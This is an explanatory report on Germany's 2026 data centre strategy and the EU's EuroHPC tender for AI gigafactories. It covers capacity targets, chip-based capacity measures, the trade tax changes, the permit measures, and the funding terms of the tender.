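# Germany's 2026 data centre strategy and the EU's AI gigafactories

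## Data centres, computing capacity and who decides on them

Germany and the European Union both moved in 2026 to expand computing capacity for artificial intelligence. On 18 March the German government sent parliament its data centre strategy, the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026). By 2030, the government aims to at least double the country's data centre capacity and at least quadruple the part used for AI and high-performance computing (large scientific and engineering simulations). On 30 July the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories. Companies would build and run these very large AI computing sites, and the EU and its member states would buy computing time on them.

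Germany's strategy is mostly a plan to make it easier for private operators to build data centres, while the EU's decision is a purchase. The two would overlap if a gigafactory were built in Germany. It would add to the capacity that the German government wants to quadruple, and German public funds would have to match the EU's contribution. It would also need a German building permit and grid connection, both of which the strategy is meant to speed up.

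### What AI changes in a data centre

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and the power supply, cooling, backup generators and network lines they need to run without interruption. Some companies run their own data centres, while others put their machines in a shared building (colocation) or rent computing capacity from a cloud provider. Germany has about 2,000 data centres of more than 100 kilowatts, according to the German federal government. Roughly 100 of them exceed 5 megawatts (MW), and these hold nearly half of the capacity.

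Most of these buildings contain ordinary servers with general-purpose processors. AI work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so operators install accelerators for it. These are chips, mostly made by Nvidia, that perform thousands of multiplications at once. Fast links connect the accelerators so that many can work on one task.

Accelerators use a lot of power in little space. A rack, or cabinet, of ordinary servers typically draws 5 to 10 kilowatts. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) lists one of the newest accelerators, AMD's MI455X, at 2,500 watts. In a rack of 72, a common number in current designs, the chips alone would draw 180 kilowatts, more than the smallest of those 2,000 German data centres. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Fans cannot remove that much heat from a single rack, so operators pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips. An AI data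 centre therefore needs pipework and stronger floors and electrical equipment, and converting an older building can be slow and costly. The Bundesregierung lists the hesitant adoption of direct hot-water cooling as one of Germany's weaknesses.

The needs of such a site also depend on the work it does. To train an AI model, chips repeatedly run examples through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips share one job and must exchange results after each step before the next can begin, so a slow link or a broken chip can hold up all the others. Training therefore requires many similar chips close together for weeks or months. The distance to future users matters little.

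Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, consists of millions of separate requests. One chip or a small group of chips can process each request, so an operator can spread the load over many sites. But the operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, and some uses, such as controlling factory machines, require such short delays that the computers have to be nearby.

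The gigafactory contracts allow for this difference. Public buyers will normally share the machines with commercial customers, but for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, they can request one undivided block of chips. The operator must then provide it as far as possible, under EuroHPC JU's terms. How much capacity each activity will need is hard to predict. Developers now spend much of their effort on post-training, which itself involves inference because the model produces many answers and learns from the scores they receive. The Bundesregierung cites a study by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Interface, according to which demand for the different kinds of work could shift considerably within a few years.

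### Megawatts, chips and computing work

The three common measures of a data centre's size are the electrical power the site can supply, the number of chips it holds, and the computing work those chips can do.

Germany states its targets in IT connection capacity, the electrical power available to the computers in a data centre, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). The research institute Borderstep, whose figures the federal government relies on, puts the national total at 2,980 MW. This excludes cooling and other overheads, which in German data centres use an average of 0.43 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

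Data centres use much less power than their connection capacity allows. German data centres consumed about 21 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of 2.4 GW. Excluding overheads, the computers drew about 1.7 GW, a little over half of what they could have drawn.

Grid operators and planners can directly use a capacity figure in megawatts, and it stays valid when the owner replaces the machines, but it does not show what kind of machines they are. Estimates of AI computing capacity, the part of the total that serves AI and high-performance computing, therefore depend a good deal on what the analyst includes. Borderstep puts Germany's at just under 500 MW. The consultancy Deloitte, which counts every data centre that could in principle run AI, puts it at 1.6 GW for the same year, more than three times as much.

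Counting chips avoids that problem and creates another, because chips differ so much. An Nvidia chip of 2026 can do several times the work of one from 2022. Hence the H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses a mixed collection of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2022, that would do the same work. There are several ways to calculate it. EuroHPC JU has laid down its own for the tender, and it starts from two figures for each chip: how fast it calculates and how fast it can fetch data from memory. For every number format that the chip handles, the formula is

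P = 1 ÷ ( 1 ÷ (I × B ÷ f) + 1 ÷ C )

where C is the number of operations per second, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I a fixed number of operations per byte (0.25 for 16-bit numbers). The factor f, set at 0.001, allows for the fact that a chip reuses data it has already loaded. In effect the formula adds the time for fetching to the time for calculating. Nvidia's published figures for the H100 are 3.35 terabytes and about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The formula turns these into some 453 trillion, less than half of the advertised speed.

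A weighted sum then combines the formats: 5% for 32-bit numbers, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit. Dividing by the H100's own total of 501.08 gives the score. The EuroHPC JU list includes these:

| Chip | Score in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 0.68 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 |
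| Nvidia GB300 (in racks of 72) | 4.55 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin (in racks of 72) | 7.26 |

JUPITER, the supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany that the tender uses as its reference point, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents. About 5,300 GB300 chips or 3,300 Vera Rubin chips would match it.

The scores hold only for the mixture of work that the weights assume. The H100 cannot calculate in 4-bit formats and scores nothing for them, while newer chips can and score higher as a result. Using Nvidia's published specifications and EuroHPC's own formula, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit work, not 3.2 times, a difference that a developer training in 16-bit numbers would notice. The unit also describes what chips can do when they run. The work a site does in a year depends on how many hours its chips are busy and how well the software uses them.

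The measures can diverge widely. As an invented example, suppose an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, and a GB300 needs 1.9.

| Site | IT connection capacity | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centre with ordinary servers | 80 MW | 0 | 0 |
| AI site with H100 chips | 50 MW | about 36,000 | about 36,000 |
| AI site with GB300 chips | 40 MW | about 21,000 | about 96,000 |

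Each column has a different leader, and the ranking of countries also depends on what is measured. Germany is Europe's largest data centre market by capacity and number of sites, but the German government acknowledges that the country has hardly any commercial AI capacity.

### Who decides what

A company that wants to build a large data centre outside Frankfurt can decide for itself whether the project will be profitable, which chips to buy and whether another country would suit it better, but it needs someone else's consent for almost everything else.

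German towns and villages draw up their own land-use plans, a right that rests on the constitution, and a council that does not want a data centre can usually decline to zone land for one. The federal government describes approval procedures as strongly municipal and often unsuited to very large sites. The state, in this case Hesse, is the next level up. The 16 states write the building codes and the regional plans that municipal plans must respect. State authorities, or districts and cities acting under state law, issue the permits, including those for large backup generators.

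Then the company needs electricity. Four companies run Germany's high-voltage transmission grid, and several hundred run the local networks. The law requires them to connect customers on equal terms, but they can refuse if they lack the capacity. Connections are scarce and waiting times are long in the established data centre regions.

The federal government decides on none of these applications and cannot order a town council to approve one, but it can make quick approval more likely. It drafts the laws under which others decide, including those on energy, planning and emissions, and parliament passes them, in many cases with the consent of the states' chamber. It can also spend money, lower taxes on electricity and offer federal land. A federal agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, supervises the grid operators and regulates what they charge.

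The EU funds projects from its own budget and makes rules that apply in all member states, for instance on data protection, AI systems and the energy data that large data centres must report. It also enforces state aid law. The EU treaties in principle forbid governments to favour particular companies with public money where this distorts competition, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides on exceptions. In the tender, if governments want to contribute more than the EU does, EuroHPC JU requires the excess to comply with state aid law.

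### EuroHPC

EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. The European Commission lists its public members as the EU, all 27 member states and several other countries, including Norway, Serbia and Türkiye. Three industry associations are private members. EuroHPC has put 12 supercomputers into service, including JUPITER, and oversees 19 AI factories, which give researchers, start-ups and small firms access to AI computing and help them use it, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

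EuroHPC JU's Governing Board decides on strategy, funding and purchases. The Commission and every participating state each appoint one representative, according to EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board*, but ETP4HPC, one of the private members, reports that the EU holds half of the votes.

In the gigafactory tender, EuroHPC JU buys for itself and also acts as agent for the participating national authorities, signing the contracts on their behalf. A member state that wants a gigafactory promises money for a site on its territory without knowing which bidder will receive the money. The Governing Board then selects the winning bids with the help of independent experts. In guidance written before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU ruled out any role for member states in evaluating and selecting bids. One reason was state aid law, which applies only where a government is responsible for the decision to grant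 the money. The arrangement is delicate because the same states have seats on the board.

### Timeline, February 2025 to December 2026

- **February 2025:** The European Commission announces the gigafactory plan, as ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* recounts.
- **Mid-2025:** An informal call for interest draws 77 proposals, some of them for sites in Germany.
- **September 2025:** Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promises massive investment in gigafactories, in a speech quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026).
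- **16 January 2026:** The EU's member states, acting in the Council, adopt Regulation 2026/150, which adds gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks.
- **18 March 2026:** The German government sends its data centre strategy to parliament.
- **30 July 2026:** EuroHPC opens the tender, with a deadline of 12 November.
- **22 October 2026:** News emerges that the deadline has moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).
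- **5 November 2026:** EuroHPC gives bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures, as announced in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).
- **16 November 2026:** Nokia and four other firms announce a joint Nordic-Baltic bid, reports Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.
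- **3 December 2026:** The deadline for the large sites expires.

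## What Germany's strategy of March 2026 promises

The data centre strategy is a government plan, not a law. The cabinet adopted it on 18 March 2026 and sent it to parliament for information, which requires no vote. Operators cannot use it to claim a permit or a power connection, and nobody can sue the government for missing the targets. Where a promise needs new rules or money, a bill or a budget still has to pass.

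### The starting point and the two targets

The government set two targets for IT connection capacity in 2030, each as a multiple of its 2025 level. The strategy states only the multiples, from which the megawatt figures for 2030 are calculated.

| | 2025 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 2,980 MW | at least double: about 5,960 MW |
| Of which AI and high-performance computing | just under 500 MW | at least quadruple: about 2,000 MW |

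Germany's roughly 2,000 larger data centres and its smaller IT installations used about 21 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 4% of national consumption. More than a third of the capacity is in and around Frankfurt, where land and grid connections are running short. *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, puts consumption in 2026 at about 23 terawatt-hours and investment at a record €23.5 billion, up 57%.

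Germany's data centre capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2025. The government wants it to double again within five years, which requires growth of about 15% a year overall and about 32% a year for AI capacity. AI's share of the total would rise from a sixth to a third, and AI sites would make up about half of the new capacity.

The size of the AI target depends on the starting figure. Borderstep puts AI and high-performance computing at 15% of total capacity, which is closer to 450 MW than 500 MW, and quadrupling 450 MW gives 1.8 GW. Quadrupling Deloitte's much broader count of 1.6 GW would give 6.4 GW, more than the target for all data centres. The government must therefore be using the narrower count, which puts its AI target close to what Borderstep expects for 2030 anyway.

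The end date is also imprecise. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger (2026), told parliament on 16 April that Germany would reach more than six gigawatts in three and a half years (*Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie*). That would be late 2029, whereas "by 2030" could also mean the end of 2030.

### Twenty-eight measures in three fields

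The strategy has ten measures on energy and sustainability, six on sites and land, and twelve on technology and sovereignty. The government wants to start all of them by March 2027 and, where possible and appropriate, finish them by then. The table lists the most important.

| Field | Subject | What the government promised | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Grid connections | Propose new rules for allocating scarce capacity | Grid operators |
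| Energy | Flexible connections | Press for model contracts | Grid and data centre operators |
| Energy | Efficiency and waste heat | Propose a revised energy efficiency law in 2026 | Parliament |
| Energy | Electricity costs | Continue subsidies and seek relief from carbon costs | European Commission |
| Sites | Priority areas | Develop a concept for especially suitable sites | Grid operators, states, municipalities |
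| Sites | Guidance | Write criteria and a handbook for choosing sites | States, municipalities |
| Sites | Trade tax | Examine a larger share for host municipalities | Parliament, including the states' chamber |
| Sites | Permits | Look for delays and share good practice | States, municipalities |
| Technology | AI gigafactory | Support at least one in Germany | A private consortium, EuroHPC |
| Technology | AI in public administration | Hold a tender for a cloud platform | Bidders |
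| Technology | European cloud, AI and chip technology | Take part in joint European projects | Other member states, companies |

Most of these are promises to propose, examine, develop or ask. A ministry can start a dialogue on time by inviting people to a meeting, and none of the 28 measures has an estimate of the megawatts it would add. The March 2027 deadline is therefore a weak test of whether Germany is on course for its targets.

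The energy measures also depend heavily on others. Data centres compete for grid connections with battery projects, whose developers have requested well over 100 GW of connection capacity from the four transmission grid operators. The government wants to let these operators reserve capacity for data centres. In the local grids, it wants reservations to depend on how far a project has progressed. Wildberger promised parliament that speculative applications would have to wait. The transmission operators had meanwhile begun their own reform, which replaces first come, first served with allocation by project maturity. *Federal Government adopts first national Data Centre Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, criticises the lack of coordination between the two efforts.

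A flexible connection agreement lets a site start with the power the grid can spare and draw more later. The law has provided for such agreements since 2025 but leaves their content to the parties, so the strategy calls for model contracts.

On electricity prices, the government can continue federal subsidies for renewable energy and the transmission grid by itself. But it needs the European Commission's approval before data centres can join the scheme that refunds energy-intensive companies part of the carbon costs in their power bills. The government also wants to look for a tax exemption for donated waste heat together with the Commission, because many operators would give their heat to a local heating network for free but still owe tax on it.

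### A larger share of the trade tax

Trade tax (*Gewerbesteuer*) is a tax on business profits and a major source of income for German municipalities. If a company has sites in several municipalities, the law normally divides the tax base among them according to the wages the company pays in each. Data centres need a lot of land and electricity but few staff, so most of the tax can go to the city where the company has its offices and little to the municipality with the data centre.

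In March the government promised only to examine a different split. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, agreed on 2 July to introduce one. They conceded in their paper that municipalities hardly profit from a data centre under the current system (quoted in Frischholz, 2026, *Mehr Gewerbesteuer soll Akzeptanz für Rechenzentren erkaufen*). On 4 September the chancellor sent a bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states.

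The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026) would base one tenth of the split on wages and nine tenths on electrical connection capacity. A similar rule with the same ratio already applies to wind farms. Only non-redundant capacity would count, so a municipality would not gain from a second supply line that serves only as a backup.

A hypothetical company has its offices in a city and its only data centre in a village. It pays €3 million in trade tax. Both places apply the same tax rate, and this example leaves out the offices' small power connection.

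| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wages | 90% | 10% |
| Share of connection capacity | 0% | 100% |
| Trade tax under the current rule | €2.70 million | €0.30 million |
| Trade tax under the bill | €0.27 million | €2.73 million |

The village's share rises from 10% to 91%, which is a tenth of its 10% share of wages plus nine tenths of its 100% share of capacity. The company pays the same total if the village and the city charge the same rate. But municipalities set their own rates, so the company's bill would fall if the village charges less than the city and rise if it charges more. Frischholz reports that an industry alliance hosted by eco, the internet industry association, welcomed the plan on condition that it redistributes existing revenue and does not add to operators' costs.

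The rule would affect fewer places than the example suggests. It applies only to businesses that do nothing but run data centres, as eco points out in its comments on the draft. A bank with its own data centre would stay under the wage rule, as would a cloud provider that sells software through the same business. A company whose only site is the data centre already pays all its trade tax there. The government could not estimate how many companies the rule would affect, because it is aimed mainly at data centres that do not exist yet.

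Municipalities may also have to wait for the money. Trade tax depends on profit, and the federal government currently lets companies write off up to 30% a year on movable equipment such as servers if they buy it before 2028. This makes building cheaper, but it also lowers taxable profit in the first years of operation, soon after a municipality has debated the site with its residents.

Bitkom supports the rule's aim in its comments on the draft (Bitkom, *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027*, 2026). The municipalities' association, the DStGB (2026), commenting jointly with the association of rural districts, calls the new split only one building block. It wants the federal government and the states to examine further payments like those that host communities can receive from wind and solar parks. Unlike a share of the trade tax, payments based on electricity use would also arrive in years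 when the operator makes no profit.

### Faster permits

Operators find the planning and permit procedures too long and too complicated, and think they vary too much from place to place. The federal government acknowledges in the strategy that many of these procedures are not designed for a large campus.

The strategy offers two remedies. One is a "practice check", in which the federal government goes through the procedures with operators to find delays. The check covers planning law, building permits and the emissions procedures for backup power, with particular attention to digital applications. It is meant to find improvements under existing law first and to identify legal changes where these make sense. The other is a regular exchange in which federal, state and municipal authorities compare their experience and collect good examples.

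These measures do not by themselves shorten any procedure, and the cabinet's decision did not immediately change the steps that applicants face. The strategy sets no time limit for the authorities, gives data centres no priority over other applicants and leaves environmental standards in place.

What the federal government can do after the check depends on what is causing the delays. It can draft amendments only to federal law, and a new law may not help if an authority lacks staff. Legal changes would also take time, and one passed in 2028 would come late for a site that has to be running by 2030.

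The priority areas could in principle shorten the process more. The government is thinking of former power stations, mines and industrial plants that already have roads, some of the necessary supply lines and a grid connection no other large user needs. Special rules could apply to these areas. But in March the government had not decided on the areas or the rules, and promised only to develop a concept with the grid operators, states and municipalities. It also wants to produce a list of criteria and a handbook for municipalities with little experience of data centres, drawing on existing work from Hesse and elsewhere.

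### At least one gigafactory, if the budget allows

The best-known technology measure is the promise to support at least one AI gigafactory in Germany. A German private data centre operator should lead the consortium, and the business must pay for itself by serving European companies. Researchers, public authorities and the federal security agencies would also use the gigafactory. The government also wants at least some of the chips in the gigafactories to come from a European designer.

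The government can back a German bid, but EuroHPC selects the sites. The strategy's timetable is also out of date. In March the government expected EuroHPC to choose up to five sites in the summer of 2026, but EuroHPC opened the tender only at the end of July, for up to seven sites.

The other technology measures are smaller or less definite. The government wants to work with the states to gradually expand the AI capacity of university computing centres. It plans to help research institutes buy quantum computers and to fund research into sustainable data centres. It also wants public authorities to act more often as anchor customers for European providers, making large advance commitments that help projects get financing, but it does not say how much they should buy.

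The strategy has no budget of its own. Any of its 28 measures that requires additional federal spending can go ahead only if the money is available in the federal budget.

The government gave more detail on 31 July in reply to a written question from the opposition party Die Linke. According to the Bundesregierung's *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), no federal programme specifically funds the construction or expansion of private data centres through grants or tax breaks. No company had received such funding since the government took office in 2025. However, the federal government will guarantee to buy computing time if a German gigafactory bid wins. It also has money for a joint European project on computing spread across many smaller sites close to users, with at most €5 million in 2026 and €80 million in the draft budget for 2027.

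Data centres get the same general tax relief as other businesses. Besides the faster write-offs, the corporate tax rate will fall from 15% to 10%, by one percentage point a year from 2028. This relief could be worth more to a large AI site than any measure in the strategy, because such a site spends most of its money on chips and other equipment.

### How the government will check its targets

Die Linke also asked which data centres would produce the promised doubling. The federal government replied that it has no full list of the sites that companies are planning or building, partly because the investors are mostly private. Companies have given it further information about some projects in confidence, which it will not publish.

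The government plans to update the strategy every 12 months, starting in March 2027, and to report each time on the status of each measure and its intended effect. It will first check the growth in capacity against the targets at the end of the parliamentary term, so that the measures have time to work. The term ends in early 2029 unless there is an early election. If Germany is behind by then, the next government will have one or two years to catch up, which is probably too short to plan, connect and build a large site from scratch.

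The members of parliament also asked what the government would measure and with which data. The government defended IT connection capacity as the international standard and the best basis for comparison, but did not name a data source. Under this measure, a half-empty building with a 100 MW connection would count as 100 MW, and installing faster chips on the same connection would not raise the total.

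### Progress by December 2026

The trade tax rule has advanced furthest, going from a promise to examine it to a bill in less than six months. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, first debated the bill on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Erste Lesung des Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes*. The Bundesrat then asked for changes, as Leersch (2026) reports in *Bundesrat verlangt Änderungen bei Zuschlagsbesteuerung*. On 2 December the CDU politician Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, was still promising host municipalities a larger share of the tax, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026).

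The rule is one paragraph in a large income tax reform that cannot become law without the Bundesrat's consent. From 2028 the reform would cost the states about €2.4 billion a year and the municipalities about €0.9 billion. A dispute over income tax could therefore delay a change for data centres that industry and municipalities both support. The DStGB found it hard to understand why the government had not put the rule into its annual tax bill instead. If the reform passes as drafted, the new split will apply from the 2027 tax year.

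The government has also kept its promise to propose a revised energy efficiency law. The cabinet approved the bill on 24 June. It would give data centres more time to meet efficiency requirements and switch to renewable electricity, according to Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026). In late September Bitkom (2026) was still asking for amendments. A month later Burtscher's *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (2026) criticised the government's plan to loosen the rules. Operators had little time left, because the existing law requires them to cover all their electricity use with renewable power from 1 January 2027.

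The federal government has promised to buy computing time at the gigafactory, but the rest depends on the tender. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December, so EuroHPC could not have chosen among them before then. The government had money for the European project on distributed computing for 2026, but in July it still had to publish the criteria and invite companies to express an interest.

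Some of the 28 measures were already in place before March, such as the federal subsidies for renewable energy and grid costs. The government had also amended an ordinance at the end of 2025 to stop other applicants from blocking grid connections for years. The government's first full progress report on most of the remaining measures, including the practice check and the priority areas, is due in March 2027.

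The record investment of 2026 is not evidence that the strategy works, because large data centres take years to plan. In the strategy, the government attributed part of the expected growth in AI capacity to projects that companies had announced in 2025.

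## What the EU offers: AI factories and the gigafactory tender

The EU has two programmes for AI computing. It funds the AI factories together with participating countries, whereas companies would own the far larger gigafactories and sell most of the capacity.

### The AI factories

An AI factory combines a supercomputer with staff who help people use it. Users get computing time, help with preparing their data, training courses and technical advice, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). Start-ups and small and medium-sized firms get this support free. They do not have to be based in the host country, so a start-up in Hamburg can apply for time on a machine in Finland or Italy. Researchers and public authorities can apply too.

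EuroHPC chose the 19 sites in three rounds: seven in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six in October 2025. They are in 16 countries, and several have a speciality. The Dutch site focuses on sensitive data such as health records, the one in Galicia on human, animal and environmental health, and the Romanian one on small firms that have so far only bought AI from others. Another 13 sites, called antennas, give countries without an AI factory local advice and remote access to a partner factory's computer.

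EuroHPC has selected 19 sites for AI factories, but some had to wait for their supercomputers. In March and April 2026, it was still inviting suppliers to bid for the Dutch site's machine (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

The two German sites are in Stuttgart and Jülich. EuroHPC chose Stuttgart's HammerHAI in the first round, and a new machine designed for AI is planned there. It chose the Jülich site in the second round. That site uses JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing an H100-type accelerator. AI users share JUPITER with scientists who run climate models and other simulations.

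The whole network is a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Even if all of that went to the 19 main sites, each would get less than €140 million on average. EuroHPC estimates that one gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, about 30 times as much. The EU and its member states do not want to pay for that themselves, so they chose a different model.

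### Regulation 2026/150 and the two forms of support

Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026, made gigafactories part of EuroHPC's work and sets the main terms. The EU's purchases from a gigafactory may not exceed 17% of the cost of its computing equipment, and the member states must at least match the EU's money. A body with one representative from the Commission and one from each national buyer supervises every site, and the owners need its approval for major changes to their ownership, finances or purpose.

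The regulation allows two forms of public support, which EuroHPC JU explained in guidance before the tender. Under the first, public bodies pay part of the cost of the computers, networks, racks and cooling in advance. Under the second, they commit to buying computing time and pay for it over about five years. In both cases they receive a share of the site's capacity for five years. EuroHPC JU originally wanted to let each consortium choose, and to make the payments for computing time higher to compensate for the money arriving later.

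The tender offers no funding beyond the purchase, so a consortium must finance the building and all the equipment itself. The public payments start only when the site is ready to operate. This protects taxpayers if a consortium never finishes its site, but the delay makes the money worth less to the consortium. For example, if the EU pays €100 million in five equal yearly instalments and the consortium's investors expect a return of 8%, the payments are worth about €80 million to them on opening day. When the consortium signs the contract, up to 18 months earlier, the payments are worth as little as about €71 million.

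The consortium also has to supply computing time in return for the money. Its main benefit is having the EU and the host country as anchor customers for five years.

### Who may bid

A single company or a consortium of companies, investors and public bodies can bid. EuroHPC prefers bidders to set up a separate company for the project. The lead member, called the coordinator, must be established in the EU and under European control, and the site must be in an EU member state. Other participants can come from many countries outside the EU, including the United States.

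The EuroHPC JU specifications require the participants in a bid to have a combined average turnover of more than €200 million a year. In the past three years they must also have:

- built at least one data centre of 5 MW or more,
- operated at least one of that size, and
- earned at least €5 million from selling AI computing or data centre services to a range of customers.

These requirements are low for a project that has to reach 120 or 150 MW. A firm can qualify by having built a project one twenty-fourth the size of the smaller kind of gigafactory. The experts who assess the bids can still give an inexperienced consortium a low score, and they must reject any bid that gets fewer than 7 of the 12 points for experience and management.

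EuroHPC considers a bid only if the proposed host country's government has promised to pay its share. By the end of July, 18 member states had signed the agreement to buy jointly, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. The nine that had not signed included the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria.

If a country has promised funding but EuroHPC selects no site there, its government owes nothing, though it may buy computing time from a gigafactory elsewhere. If several good bids come from the same country, its funding may cover only the best one. EuroHPC then has to pass over the others, even if they score higher than winning bids from other countries.

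### Two sizes, built in two phases

EuroHPC has divided the tender into two lots with separate rankings. Lot 1 is for up to four medium-sized gigafactories and Lot 2 is for up to three large ones. Each site starts small and expands in a second phase.

| For each site | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing capacity, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum computing capacity, phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
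| Power for computing, phase 1 (guide value) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Power for computing, phase 2 (minimum) | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU purchases, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Additional EU purchases, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The minimum sizes follow from the EU's definition of a gigafactory, which requires at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the largest AI factory has. Three to four times JUPITER's capacity is 72,000 to 96,000 H100-equivalents, which EuroHPC rounded up. In phase 1, however, a Lot 1 site only has to match JUPITER. The seven sites together would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2.

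The minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents applies only to Lot 2, and about 13,800 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would meet it. Press reports often describe these units as chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, writes that every site will have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

The progress in chips also means that the minimum power supply is now more than the minimum computing capacity needs. AMD's MI455X draws 2.5 kilowatts and counts as 6.8 H100-equivalents. A Lot 1 site could reach the minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents with about 11,000 of these chips, which would draw 28 MW. Servers, networks and cooling also need power, but hardly enough to bring the total to the required 120 MW. A consortium that meets the power requirement with current chips could therefore build far more computing capacity than the minimum. It may also propose a smaller power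 supply if it can justify this to EuroHPC.

A gigafactory can consist of several sites, in one country or more, but at least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. EuroHPC allows a cross-border project one site per country and treats it as a single bid. If only one of the sites is full-sized, the EU divides its money among them in proportion to their computing capacity. For a project with 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another, four fifths of the EU's purchases would go to the first site and one fifth to the second. Smaller member states can therefore take part without hosting a full gigafactory.

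### €10 billion, of which €2 billion is firm

The EU originally planned up to five gigafactories and raised the number to seven after strong interest from member states and industry, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). The public money adds up as follows:

| | EU, current budget | EU, next budget | Member states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
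| Four Lot 1 sites | €0.4 billion | up to €1.6 billion | up to €2 billion | up to €4 billion |
| Three Lot 2 sites | €0.6 billion | up to €2.4 billion | up to €3 billion | up to €6 billion |
| All seven | €1 billion | up to €4 billion | up to €5 billion | up to €10 billion |

The EU's share is therefore up to €500 million for each Lot 1 site and €1 billion for each Lot 2 site. The member states' column shows their contributions if they match the EU's money exactly. In its press release of 30 July, EuroHPC JU expects more than €20 billion from private investors, which brings the total to about €30 billion.

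Only the funding for phase 1 is firm. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current long-term budget, which ends in 2027, and the member states have committed the same amount. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) also puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion.

The other €4 billion from the EU depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on. The EU also has to set up a successor to EuroHPC and release the money in its annual budgets, and the consortia have to meet their obligations from phase 1. If the money does not come, the public buyers owe nothing beyond phase 1. Each consortium's 12-month expansion period would then never begin, and the EU could end up with Lot 1 sites no larger than JUPITER.

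The 17% limit might keep public spending below the full €10 billion, even with a generous new budget. A Lot 2 consortium must spend at least €5.9 billion on computing equipment for the EU to buy €1 billion of computing time from its site. That is more than the €4 billion to €5 billion that EuroHPC estimates for an entire gigafactory, although it calls this estimate a minimum. The EU could buy at most €850 million of computing time from a site with €5 billion of equipment. A Lot 1 site needs at least €2.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €500 million.

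Together, the seven sites would have to buy about €29 billion of equipment to receive the maximum. The EU puts the total investment at €30 billion, which would leave little for land, buildings and power lines.

The split into €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private money is also somewhat misleading. The public buyers pay only for computing time they receive, so the consortia have to raise the full construction cost from investors and lenders. The public purchases then help them earn it back over five years.

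### How much computing time the public gets

EuroHPC signs a six-and-a-half-year framework contract with each winner, which allows up to 18 months for construction and five years of operation. Under this contract, it places separate orders for phases 1 and 2. The operators can bill every quarter for what they have delivered, according to EuroHPC JU's June presentation.

The share of a gigafactory that public users get depends on the price the winner has offered, because EuroHPC has a fixed sum to spend and the tender specifications do not reserve a fixed percentage. The table shows this for phase 1, with invented prices. It assumes that the EU and the host country together spend €200 million on a Lot 1 site and €400 million on a Lot 2 site, and both sites have the minimum size.

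| Price per H100-equivalent and hour | Public share of a Lot 1 site | Public share of a Lot 2 site |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 18% | 23% |
| €2 | 9% | 11% |
| €4 | 5% | 6% |

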